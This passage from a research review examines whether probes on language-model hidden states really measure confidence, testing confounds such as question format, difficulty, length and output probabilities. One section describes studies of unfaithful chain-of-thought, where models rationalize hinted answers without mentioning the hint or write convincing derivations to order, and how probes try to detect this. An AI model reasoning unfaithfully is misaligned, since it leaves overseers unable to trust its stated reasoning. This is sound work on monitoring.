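| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

The entropy probe scored below sampled entropy in all twelve combinations of model and question set, although for one model the two were nearly equal on TriviaQA and BioASQ. Kossen and colleagues also found that their probes did not match sampling. So unlike the thermometer, neither set of probes did better than its criterion. The newer probes were trained on only 700 questions per question set, and more data might narrow the gap.

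Phillips and colleagues also combined the two kinds of probe. Averaged over the twelve combinations, adding the correctness probe to the entropy probe raised AUROC by 0.046, while adding the entropy probe to the correctness probe raised it by only 0.012. The entropy probe therefore added little information about correctness that the correctness probe lacked. The combining method may understate the entropy probe's contribution, because it relied on correctness predictions for questions that the correctness probe had been trained on.

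Every probe in this study was trained and tested on the same question set, so the results don't show whether entropy labels transfer better. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, many questions had zero entropy, including some the model answered correctly and some it got wrong, so the entropy label couldn't tell them apart. The correctness probe gave these questions a range of scores and often rated the wrong answers as riskier.

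Semantic entropy did worse still as a label on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. The experiment used only five samples per question at temperature 0.7, and more samples or a higher temperature might have helped somewhat.

Some published scores for "semantic entropy probes" come from probes trained on correctness labels rather than entropy. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements, trains its method of that name on labels of "correct" and "hallucination", so its scores for that method are not evidence about training on entropy.

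### Yes-or-no questions in BioASQ

Yes-or-no questions probably explain the very high AUROCs that Kossen and colleagues got on BioASQ, but how much this format can raise the AUROC depends on the model. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 30 are yes-or-no and all 30 have low entropy. If the model is weak and has low entropy on only 14 of the other 70, a probe that detects only the format gets an AUROC of 0.84 for predicting entropy. If the model is stronger and has low entropy on 50 of the 70, the same probe gets 0.69. This fits the researchers' remark that the effect should be large for a low-accuracy model such as Llama-2-7B.

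The question format may also have affected the results on correctness, since guesses are more often right on yes-or-no questions. Only BioASQ, of the four sets, had many such questions, and the entropy probes' advantage on unfamiliar tasks was particularly large there. In the later study by Phillips and colleagues, BioASQ was also the only set on which the entropy probe beat the correctness probe for most models (three of four).

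This pattern does not prove that format is responsible, because biomedical questions differ from trivia in other ways too. For example, a correctness probe trained on trivia may have learned about the wrong topics. Scoring the yes-or-no and open-ended questions separately would show how much of the advantage remains within each format.

### The context test

Kossen and colleagues also ran an experiment meant to show that their probe captures entropy rather than a feature that accompanies it. TriviaQA supplies background passages that make the answers easy to find, but the probe had trained only on questions without passages. When they added the passages, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9 without the passages, also fell.

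The starting accuracy is surprisingly low, given that the same paper reports 64.8% for this model on TriviaQA without passages. The experiment probably used a different prompt. This does not undermine the direction of the result, but the change in entropy may be larger than under the usual conditions.

The test rules out the explanation that the probe's score depends only on a question's topic, length or format. Each question kept the same wording, so such a score could not have changed. This is evidence against the idea that the probe only detects yes-or-no questions or familiar topics.

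But the added passage is part of the input, so a probe could give lower scores whenever a prompt contains a long passage or the answer repeats words from earlier in the prompt. The training prompts contained no passages, so the probe could not have learned directly to associate them with low entropy. Even so, such a large change in the input will usually change a linear probe's score, and by chance the score could move in either direction. This probe also read the hidden state at the end of the answer, so a change in the answer could have moved the score too.

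Accuracy and entropy also changed together, so the experiment cannot show whether a score measures spread or the chance of being wrong. It would help to add two conditions, one with an irrelevant passage of the same length and one with a passage that supports a wrong answer. The table gives the expected change in a score that should be high when entropy is high.

| What the score tracks | Relevant passage | Irrelevant passage | Passage supporting a wrong answer |
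|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers | Falls | Little change | Falls if the model adopts the answer |
| Chance of being wrong | Falls | Little change | Rises or stays high |
| Presence of a passage | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The experiment covered only the relevant passages, for which all three readings predict the same result.

Kadavath and colleagues had come closer to the full design with P(IK). Adding a relevant article raised the score, from 18% to 78% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. They also added hints to school mathematics problems. Good hints were partial or complete solutions, bad hints were reasoning from the model that had led to a wrong answer, and irrelevant hints came from other problems. Bad hints produced lower scores than good ones, though they still partly misled the model. Irrelevant hints lowered the score, so P(IK) did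 not depend only on whether extra text was present.

That result does not necessarily apply to entropy probes. P(IK) was trained on correctness, and the model's weights changed during that training. Entropy measures spread, so it should respond differently to a convincing bad hint.

### Why entropy labels might transfer better

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for why probes trained on entropy do better on unfamiliar tasks than probes trained on correctness. One is that entropy is a property of the model, so the model's hidden states should contain it, whereas correctness depends on external labels that may be noisy. In support, they point out that probes predicted entropy with clearly higher AUROCs than correctness.

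That evidence is ambiguous because a label can also be easy to predict when it is contaminated by something a probe can easily detect, as the entropy labels on BioASQ seem to have been. Label noise alone also cannot explain the pattern, because noisy correctness labels would harm a probe on familiar questions as well as new ones, and the two kinds of probe did about equally well on familiar questions.

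Their other explanation is that correctness probes learn features specific to the training set, such as a field of knowledge in which the model happens to do well. This fits the results better, because such features would help on familiar questions and mislead on new ones. But it explains only why correctness probes get worse, and does not show that entropy probes detect the model's uncertainty.

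The probes might instead detect a confound that the tasks share. In any question set, questions with few plausible answers tend to get less varied and more accurate answers, while those that ask for an exact date probably get more varied and less accurate ones. A probe trained on entropy could learn to recognize these kinds of question and then predict correctness fairly well on a new task.

A simplified calculation shows that this would be enough. It assumes that correctness correlates at 0.4 with a general feature $G$ on every task. $G$ is the number of plausible answers, scored so that fewer answers give a higher value. On the training task, correctness also correlates at 0.4 with an independent feature $D$, such as a topic the model knows well, but $D$ does not predict correctness on other tasks. The correctness probe gives both features equal weight, while the entropy probe uses only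 $G$.

| Probe | Correlation with correctness, training task | Correlation with correctness, new task |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe ($G + D$) | $(0.4 + 0.4)/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.57$ | $0.4/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.28$ |
| Entropy probe ($G$ only) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The entropy probe transfers better here even though it measures nothing about the model's state. The table would be the same if $G$ were the model's internal uncertainty. Better transfer is therefore evidence that entropy labels contain fewer task-specific features, but it cannot show whether the shared feature is the intended construct.

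The shared contaminant, the number of plausible answers to a question, is most plausible as an explanation on BioASQ. It is less obvious on the other sets, where the researchers found few yes-or-no questions but the entropy probes still had an advantage. Comparing the probes on new tasks, using only questions with the same format and answer type, could separate the explanations. The advantage should shrink if it came from the number of plausible answers.

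### From constructed to annotated unfaithfulness

The same problem arises in research on unfaithful reasoning, where a model's written reasoning is not what produced its answer. People have annotated few examples, so researchers often construct their own. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested whether probes trained on constructed examples detect the unfaithfulness that human annotators marked in the benchmark FaithCoT-Bench.

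They constructed examples in two ways:

- For instructed examples, they gave a model the correct answer to a mathematics problem and told it to write a convincing derivation. The comparison examples were correct solutions that the same model had found itself.
- For hint-induced examples, they took problems that a model had got wrong and asked again, adding a tentative suggestion of the correct answer. They kept a response if the model switched to that answer without mentioning the suggestion. The comparison examples came from problems the model had solved without help.

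The researchers removed the instruction or hint from the text before reading the hidden states. Instructed examples were distinguishable from genuine solutions in all seven models tested, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.81 on new examples. The researchers made hint-induced examples with only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the only two models they could test on the human annotations.

The table separates annotated responses by whether the final answer was right, because a probe that detected errors could otherwise appear to detect unfaithfulness. Wrong answers accounted for 69% of the annotated unfaithfulness (about 52% in an earlier version of the annotations), so predicting unfaithfulness just from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of about 0.70. The last two columns are averages over all layers.

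| Model and training examples | New examples of the same kind | Annotated, wrong answers | Annotated, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructed | 0.739 | 0.431 | 0.557 |
| Llama, hint-induced | 0.752 | 0.616 | 0.555 |
| Qwen, instructed | 0.809 | – | 0.517 |
| Qwen, hint-induced | 0.835 | 0.484 | 0.425 |

Only one of these transfer results, the 0.616 for Llama, was statistically significant. Probes trained on instructed examples did not transfer to either group of annotated responses. Chen and colleagues call the labels on instructed examples provenance-inherited, because they follow from the prompt that produced each response. The probe may have learned to detect when a model is following an instruction to justify something, which may not resemble what happens when a model rationalizes an answer unprompted.

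Angdembay and colleagues describe the instructed examples as the easiest to classify, and conclude that the cleanest construction was the least valid. "Easiest" is not quite right by AUROC, since the hint-induced examples scored slightly higher in both models. The description fits better when the probe is compared with simpler methods. For Qwen, surface features of the text gave 0.545 on the instructed examples, far below the probe's 0.809. On the hint-induced examples, a classifier trained on the text reached 0.751, compared with 0.835 for the probe. A researcher with only these results would reasonably have preferred the instructed set, which failed to transfer.

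The researchers also checked whether question difficulty could explain the transfer for Llama, since the hint-induced examples all came from problems the model had first got wrong. A probe given only the question scored 0.646 on new hint-induced examples but 0.413 on the annotated ones, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the transfer score of 0.616.

The positive result still needs replication. It comes from 144 annotated responses, and Qwen showed no transfer from the same kind of mathematics problems. With hint-induced examples made from logic questions instead, Qwen showed weak transfer (0.553) and Llama showed none. The hint labels are also noisy. When asked again without a hint, Llama solved 59% of the problems it had supposedly needed one for. Oddly, examples with right answers transferred only to annotated responses with wrong ones, though the Llama test included just 26 unfaithful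 responses with right answers.

One behavioural measure in the study would have been an even worse label. It removes steps from the written reasoning one at a time and records how much the probability of the final answer changes, assuming that a response is faithful if its answer depends on the steps. Against the human annotations, its AUROC was 0.349, so more often than not it scored unfaithful responses as more faithful than faithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas an invented justification no longer supports the answer. A probe could learn to predict this measure very accurately and would then also tend to score unfaithful responses as more faithful.

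### Factuality probes on a model's own answers

Changing the test data can have a similar effect on probes trained to recognize true statements. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis et al., 2025) re-examined a probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, a small neural network that reads a language model's hidden state at the end of a sentence. Azaria and Mitchell had trained it on sentences built from templates, with false versions made by random substitution, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion."

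Servedio and colleagues first reproduced the published results. On topics left out of training, a probe on a middle layer of Llama-2-7B classified about 83% of sentences correctly. The researchers then made the false sentences more plausible by using substitutions to which the language model assigned high probability. Accuracy at that layer fell to 74% for probes trained on the original sentences and 77% for probes trained on the new ones. The probes had therefore learned to do more than detect absurd statements.

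In their last test, they used sentences that the models had written. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept only questions on which about half the answers were correct. Average accuracy fell to between 55% and 59%, depending on the layer and model, even when the probes also trained on sentences of this kind. On similar data from TruthfulQA, it was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

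The choice of questions explains part of the drop. When a question has equally many right and wrong answers, its difficulty, topic and format are the same for both, so the probe cannot use them to tell the answers apart. Semantic entropy would not help either, because all the answers to a question share one entropy value. The test therefore removes most of the differences between questions that help probes on ordinary question sets, and measures whether the hidden state distinguishes a true answer from a false answer to the same question.

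The test is also unusually hard, because the researchers chose questions on which the model's answers varied, and the model may have no firm internal record of which answer is true. The models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B, were already old, and a larger model might do better. The low accuracy shows that success on template sentences does not carry over to this setting, but it does not show that hidden states never contain information about truth.

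Some errors suggest that the probe was sensitive to wording. It gave a probability of 0.79 to the true statement that Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk, and 0.85 to the same sentence with cow's milk. When the model reworded the true statement to begin with "The milk of sheep", the probability fell to 0.49.

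## Control experiments on what the probe reads

A control experiment removes one rival explanation for a probe's score and measures how much of the score remains. These explanations include memorized labels, features of the question, difficulty, the model's output probabilities and length. None of the experiments below trained a probe on answer agreement, and most used correctness labels. Applying each result to agreement therefore requires a separate argument.

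### Could the probe learn any labels?

A flexible enough probe might do well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar does not help predict random tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

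| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task, but it could memorize almost any tags. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

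*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best way to solve the control task is pure memorization, which makes it unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by roughly how many bits it takes to encode the labels given the hidden states, and argues that this requires less tuning of the probe.

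Copying the control directly would achieve little for confidence probes. Most questions appear only once, so no probe could predict a random label on a new question, and the control probe would score 0.5. The control is useful when the random labels are assigned to something that appears in both training and test data, such as a topic or a format.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* adapts the idea to probes that predict whether patching, which copies a hidden state from written reasoning into another run of the model, will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other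 link between state and label. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

The same shuffle would work for agreement labels, using question format instead of position. In the imagined test set of yes-or-no and open-ended questions, the control probe would be trained on correctness labels shuffled within each format. It could match the format detector's AUROC of 0.65, which would make the detector's selectivity zero.

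### Features of the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, divide the information in a hidden state into two parts. Question-side information, $s_Q$, is what any reader could get from the question, such as its topic. Model-side information, $s_M$, is specific to the model, such as whether it has stored the fact. Their labels record correctness, and they describe three shortcuts by which a probe could predict correctness from $s_Q$ alone:

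- **Incomplete reference answers.** One question asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A probe can learn to predict "wrong" for every question about a person's field.
- **Topic.** If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe can do well by recognizing history questions.
- **Question type.** On Mintaka, a set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B was right on 73% of the yes-or-no questions but only 40% of those with numerical answers.

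Nobody can list every such shortcut, so Seo and colleagues estimate their total effect. They train a second predictor on question embeddings from sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which they assume is large enough to recognize topics and question types but too small to store many facts. The predictor learns whether Llama will be right without any access to Llama. Its score is the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE, and they subtract it from the probe's score:

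$$\text{AQE} = \mathcal{A}(\phi'(s')), \qquad \mathcal{A}(\phi(s_M)) \approx \mathcal{A}(\phi(s)) - \text{AQE}$$

Here $s$ is Llama's hidden state, $s'$ is the sBERT embedding, $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the trained predictors, and $\mathcal{A}$ is a performance metric such as AUROC.

Across six question sets, the AQE was between 0.67 and 0.83 in AUROC. The clearest case is ParaRel, a set of templated factual questions, where the probe reached 0.888 and the question-only predictor 0.826, a difference of only 0.062. When Seo and colleagues tested on topics left out of training, the probe fell to 0.703 and the question-only predictor to 0.576, so the difference rose to 0.128. They conclude that probes use more model-side information once the shortcuts are gone. Their differences for HotpotQA and Mintaka are harder to use because the baselines they subtract do not match the ones they report.

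The subtraction assumes that the two kinds of information add up in AUROC, which they generally do not. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a strong question-only predictor leaves little room for anything else to show. If the two kinds of information are independent and give normally distributed scores with equal spread, the quantities that add are squares:

$$z^2 = z_Q^2 + z_M^2, \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

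where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. On the original ParaRel questions, this formula implies that the model-side information alone would reach an AUROC of about 0.78. On the unfamiliar topics it implies about 0.69. So the model-side contribution doubles by subtraction but shrinks by this formula. The formula may be wrong too, because the two kinds of information probably overlap. A model tends to know less about obscure topics, for example, and the topic is visible in the question.

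The opposite error is also possible. If sBERT misses question features that Llama's hidden states contain, the difference still includes some information about the question.

The warnings about topic and question type also apply to agreement labels, since both can affect how much answers vary. A word-count baseline can check a probe trained on entropy in the same way. Agreement uses no reference, so incomplete references cannot affect it. But the Bernoulli question could still get a misleading label, because a model that can name all three fields might give a different one each time and so look unsure.

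### Difficulty that models share

A small text encoder is a weak baseline, so a stricter test is whether a model's own hidden states predict its success better than another capable model's hidden states do. Kadavath and colleagues found little difference when they had two models predict each other's success. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each target model, they trained linear probes on correctness labels, using end-of-question hidden states from the target, the other two models and an embedding model.

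On the full test sets, the target's own states gave no reliable advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a signal of one model's success also predicts the other's. They kept the trained probes but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, the target's own states gave a significant advantage for all nine combinations of model and factual question set, but none for mathematics.

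Ashuach and colleagues report a factual advantage of about 5%. This is a share of the distance between the rival probe's AUROC and 1, not a difference of 0.05 in AUROC. When they added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as both a target and a rival, the differences on TriviaQA and HotpotQA were between 0.015 and 0.034, averaged over layers. Only one of the four differences on Mintaka was significant. The advantage was near zero in early layers and grew from roughly layers 10 to 15 onward, which they think fits the retrieval of stored facts.

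The choice of test questions complicates this result. On the selected questions, exactly one model is right, so whatever predicts the other model's success predicts the target's failure. In an extreme hypothetical case, a probe can predict model B's success perfectly from B's hidden states, while model A's states contain information only about general difficulty. If the models match on 80% of questions, a probe that uses B's states to predict A's success can be right 80% of the time. On the other 20%, it is always wrong and has an AUROC of 0, while a probe on A's states scores about 0.5. Model A therefore seems to have a large advantage, even though its states contain no private information. When the probes predict B's success instead, B has an advantage too. An advantage for both models is therefore evidence that at least one has private information, but not that both do.

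The published figures suggest that the selection of questions matters. For Gemma on HotpotQA, the advantage of 0.025 was 4.8% of the rival probe's distance from a perfect score, which puts the rival probe at about 0.48 and Gemma's own at about 0.50. The largest advantage was for Gemma on TriviaQA, where the scores were about 0.50 and 0.53. Even the better probe is close to chance on these questions. Ashuach and colleagues argue that if the selected questions were just harder, both probes would suffer equally, whereas the rival probes' performance fell more. But the selection itself would also cause a larger drop for the rivals. A cleaner test would keep every question and measure how much adding the target model's hidden states improves a probe that already uses the other model's.

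Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much of a probe's success could be explained by the words in the question. They replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns, and trained probes on the model's hidden states for that sentence. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' lead over guessing on the factual sets, but none of it on a set of school mathematics problems. Much of the factual signal may therefore be the model's familiarity with the people and places in the question.

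*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) separates shared from model-specific difficulty without discarding any items. It studies models that answer questions about images, using the models' predictions and output probabilities instead of hidden-state probes. The measure of success is again correctness. Before answering any questions, each model predicted its accuracy on kinds of task such as counting objects or reading text. For pairs of tasks, the open models' predictions identified the one the model was worse at 52% of the time. The average accuracy of other models identified it 94% of the time.

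To isolate what is particular to each model, Kim and Moon regressed its accuracy on the other models' average accuracy and did the same with its predictions. The correlation between the residuals averaged 0.12, with a confidence interval that included zero. It rose to 0.26 when they replaced the predictions with the average probability the model gave its own answers on five questions of each kind. Some information about a model's own weaknesses therefore becomes available once it starts answering.

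None of these studies repeated the comparison with agreement labels, but the same design applies to them. One could train a probe on Llama's hidden states to predict how much Gemma's answers vary. If it did as well as a probe on Gemma's own states, the score would mostly reflect how open or difficult the question is for any model.

### Difficulty held fixed

Comparing answers to the same question rules out difficulty as an explanation, as in the last test by Servedio and colleagues. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* does this with Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model gave four answers to each synthetic logic puzzle. A probe trained to predict correctness used the hidden states over the question and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test excluded answers in which the model had already stated a conclusion.

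Across questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the generated tokens. But two simple question features, prompt length and the number of proof steps, gave 0.686. On 1,164 new puzzles from the two hardest levels, token probabilities and question features together did about as well as the hidden states (0.681 and 0.683). Combining all three gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for the improvement just included zero.

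The probe did better than this suggests at telling apart answers to the same puzzle. In 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, it scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for token probabilities and question features.

Instead of difficulty, the probe may be detecting something else mundane, such as signs that the model is about to answer too quickly. Across all 237 pairs pooled from the new puzzles, the incorrect answer stated its conclusion sooner in 78%. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs and 52% of the rest. Such signs are also visible in the text. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same prompt and 48 tokens picked the correct answer in 75% of the 73 pairs. The probe's result also did not clearly replicate elsewhere. It was right in 53% of pairs on school mathematics problems and 57% on a related version of the model, and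 both confidence intervals included 50%.

This test doesn't work for agreement, because agreement has only one value per question. An experimenter could instead label each answer by whether it matches the most common one. In the Australia example, the seven Sydney answers would be positive and the two Canberra answers negative. A probe that ranked Sydney higher would be tracking popularity, whereas one that ranked Canberra higher would be tracking truth. The paper does compare its correctness probe with agreement as a guide to when to abstain. Once the model has finished several answers, adding the probe to their agreement gives no measurable improvement.

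### Output confidence

A hidden-state probe may only be recovering what the model's output probabilities already contain. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested this using the loss on each token as the label, rather than correctness or agreement. This loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Carmichael uses a partial rank correlation to control for the model's highest output probability and the length of the hidden-state vector. This method ranks all the variables, regresses the probe's score and the loss on the two controls, and correlates the residuals. For GPT-2, the correlation between score and loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 with these controls, and to 0.211 when the entropy of the output distribution was added as a third.

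The loss in GPT-2 was relatively small. Across 14 models, the standard control removed 44% to 76% of the correlation, with an average of 60%. The remaining correlation also varied widely. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model kept a clear signal, while the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions fell to about the level of the study's untrained and underpowered probes. Where a signal survived, it had some practical value. On question answering, a probe trained only on encyclopedia text and allowed to flag 20% of cases caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence missed.

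Seo and colleagues found further evidence that output probabilities can compete with probes. They told the model to answer in one word and averaged its highest probabilities for the first token. On unfamiliar ParaRel topics, this average had an AUROC of 0.731 for correctness, slightly above the hidden-state probe's 0.703. On familiar topics, where the probe could use features of the question, the average did much worse than the probe (0.692 against 0.888).

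Agreement should overlap even more with output confidence. For single-letter answers, controlling for the largest output probability should remove nearly everything the probe could have learned about the label. This matters for any claim that the probe has found a state of confidence that the output does not show. The overlap is harder to predict for long answers, where agreement depends on many successive tokens.

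### Length

Subhnil and colleagues, who restarted a model from many points in its mathematics solutions, also asked whether probes can find the step where a solution goes wrong. They defined that step as the first one after which the estimated success rate never again rises above 10%. The label therefore depends on repeated sampling and a reference answer, but not on whether the samples agree with each other.

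Their main baseline uses only the number of steps. For a solution with $L$ steps, it always guesses

$$t = \text{round}(f(L-1))$$

with one fraction $f$ fitted on other problems. This works fairly well because the failing step tends to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4-billion-parameter model. A probe trained specifically to find the step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs on the same 2,289 failed solutions, where a guess counted as a hit if it fell within two steps.

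The hidden states may still contain the information. An average of five probes did beat the rule under one of two training settings. The labels come from only 4 to 16 restarts per point, and for about half of the solutions, the hidden state stored for the final step came from an earlier step. Both problems would make the probes perform worse.

A probe narrowly beat a text-only classifier at the separate task of detecting wrong answers, but a probe's errors depended on how it was trained. Some failed solutions become hopeless at a particular step, while others remain recoverable throughout. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on final correctness scored a randomly chosen hopeless solution above a recoverable one 76% of the time. Another probe on the same layers, trained partly on success rates from restarts, did so only 40% of the time. The probes also differed in design, so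 their labels may not fully explain the gap. Still, the same hidden states supported opposite rankings, which makes it hard to treat either score as the model's own confidence.

Length closely followed difficulty in the study by Bao and colleagues, so it is a plausible confound for agreement too. A probe that uses states from the end of a long solution should have to outperform a predictor based on length, whichever of the two labels it was trained on.

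### Statements outside the model's knowledge

Correctness labels also assume that the model represents each statement as true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) point out that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for representing it as false. They label statements as true, false or, in a third class, about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Ordinary two-class probes often confidently classified statements in the third class as true or false. A probe trained on all three classes found a separate signal for the third in the 16 models they studied.

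Invented questions would be a useful control for agreement probes. A model asked for the capital of a country that does not exist may give the same made-up answer every time, so its agreement is high although it has no chance of being right. A probe's signal on such questions might partly reflect the unfamiliar spelling of invented names.

### A correct verdict that the answers do not show

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that probes can find something absent from a model's behaviour. In each trial, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, received a set of premises and a conclusion and had to say whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half were invalid, made by changing one element of a valid conclusion, for example by negating it or swapping two names. The model answered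 "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated valid conclusions from foils with an AUROC of 0.964. The premises and conclusions came from 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure left out of training. A language model had written the foils, which might have shared a recognizable style, so the researchers generated 503 more with fixed rules. The probe still separated valid conclusions from foils, and it reached an AUROC of 0.897 on 73 foils that used essentially the same words as the valid conclusion in a different order.

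The label is whether the conclusion is valid. The model always outputs "YES", so it is right exactly when the conclusion is valid, which makes the label a correctness label too. The table compares the probe with weaker sources of information.

| Source | AUROC for validity |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | 0.500 |
| Word overlap between premises and conclusion | 0.759 |
| Probe, premises removed | 0.817 |
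| Probe, premises from another problem | 0.828 |
| Difference between the model's "YES" and "NO" scores | 0.887 |
| Probe, full problem | 0.964 |

The two ablations in the table show that much of the signal comes from the conclusion alone. A negated sentence often sounds implausible, and the probe reached 0.933 on negations without any premises. Plausibility helped much less when the foil swapped the roles of two things in the sentence. Removing the premises lowered the probe's score on these foils from 0.915 to 0.592, so here it must depend on comparing the conclusion with the premises.

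Villuri and colleagues built another task to rule out plausibility as an explanation. An ant moves around a grid, and the model must classify a stated final position as right or wrong. Every false position is the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone does not reveal whether it is right, and a probe that saw only the position scored 0.500. The probe with the full problem scored 0.704 on paths of two or three moves. It scored only 0.581 on paths of four to six moves, which were mostly too hard for the model, so the method does not find hidden knowledge in every case.

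Most of what the probe found was also available without hidden states. The "YES" score was higher than the "NO" score on every problem, but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cutoff on that margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. The probe's AUROC was higher than the margin's by 0.076 for this model, 0.010 for a 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 for an 8-billion-parameter one. So the model's answers failed to distinguish valid from invalid conclusions mainly because its threshold for answering "YES" was badly placed.

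Validity depends only on the text, and a probe on the hidden states of a different model, Phi-3.5, detected it with an AUROC of 0.990. The hidden states thus contain the result of a computation that other models can also perform, which is different from a model sensing its own reliability.

When Villuri and colleagues let models write their own conclusions, the results no longer supported the case for hidden knowledge. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than hidden-state probes did (0.947 against 0.818 under strict marking). These models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot in the text.

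Agreement labels would have worked well on the "YES"-only model, given enough samples. If its answers were sampled at temperature 1 and restricted to "YES" and "NO", the expected agreement would be the probability of "YES". That probability rises with the margin, so it would rank conclusions by validity as well as the margin does, at 0.887. But the best cutoff was at a margin of 2.93, where the probability of "YES" is already about 0.95. Ten samples from a problem at that margin would all be "YES" about 59% of the time, so labels computed from small batches of samples would be very noisy, and a probe would have to recover the verdict from them.

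## Comparisons of probes, stated confidence and sampling on the same questions

If probes, stated confidence and repeated sampling measure the same property of a model, their scores should agree on the same questions. Published correlations between them range from slightly below zero to 0.83. Two statistical artefacts, a ceiling effect and pooling, explain some of that range.

### A pre-registered audit

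Ghosh and colleagues applied all three methods to five open models from the Qwen2.5 family. Four are instruction-tuned, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the fifth is the base version of the 7-billion-parameter model. Three of the six question sets test factual retrieval: popular subjects from PopQA (short questions with one-entity answers), obscure subjects from PopQA, and SimpleQA, which is difficult by design. The other three test reasoning: school mathematics from GSM8K, easy problems from MATH, and hard problems from MATH. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set, which Ghosh and colleagues call cells, has 500 questions.

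The model answered each question ten times, and the probe was trained to predict from the hidden state at the end of the question whether the semantic entropy of those answers was above the cell's median. Ghosh and colleagues stress that the probes therefore predict how much the answers vary in meaning, not whether they are correct. They set their hypotheses and pass criteria before collecting data, and most of the hypotheses failed.

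| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Three ways of asking for confidence correlate at 0.60 or more | Falsified |
| Sampling is best calibrated, then probes, then stated confidence | Falsified |
| Disagreements between methods fall into types that depend on the question and recur across cells | Not supported |
| The base and instruction-tuned 7B models differ in how well the methods match | Untestable, because the base model used only two of five confidence labels |
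| Probes start to work at an earlier layer for retrieval than for reasoning, and earlier in larger models | Partly supported |

Only the first half of the last prediction held up. A probe's onset is the first layer at which its AUROC reaches 0.65. At the five depths originally planned, onset came 13.6 percentage points of depth later for reasoning than for retrieval, but an exact permutation test gave p = 0.052. Ghosh and colleagues then repeated the analysis at 21 depths, with a stricter rule that they wrote after seeing the first results. Average onset was at 7% of the network's depth for retrieval and 28% for reasoning (p = 0.004). Without GSM8K, this gap shrinks from 21 to 13 points.

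### How much the wording predicts

An onset one or two layers into the network may not mean that the model detects almost immediately whether it can recall a fact, because the words of the question alone can predict this. Ghosh and colleagues compared the probe with a question-only baseline, a classifier that counts the words in the question and gives rare words more weight. In 9 of the 11 retrieval cells, the baseline did better than the probe at its onset layer. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on popular subjects, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.882 and the probe 0.864.

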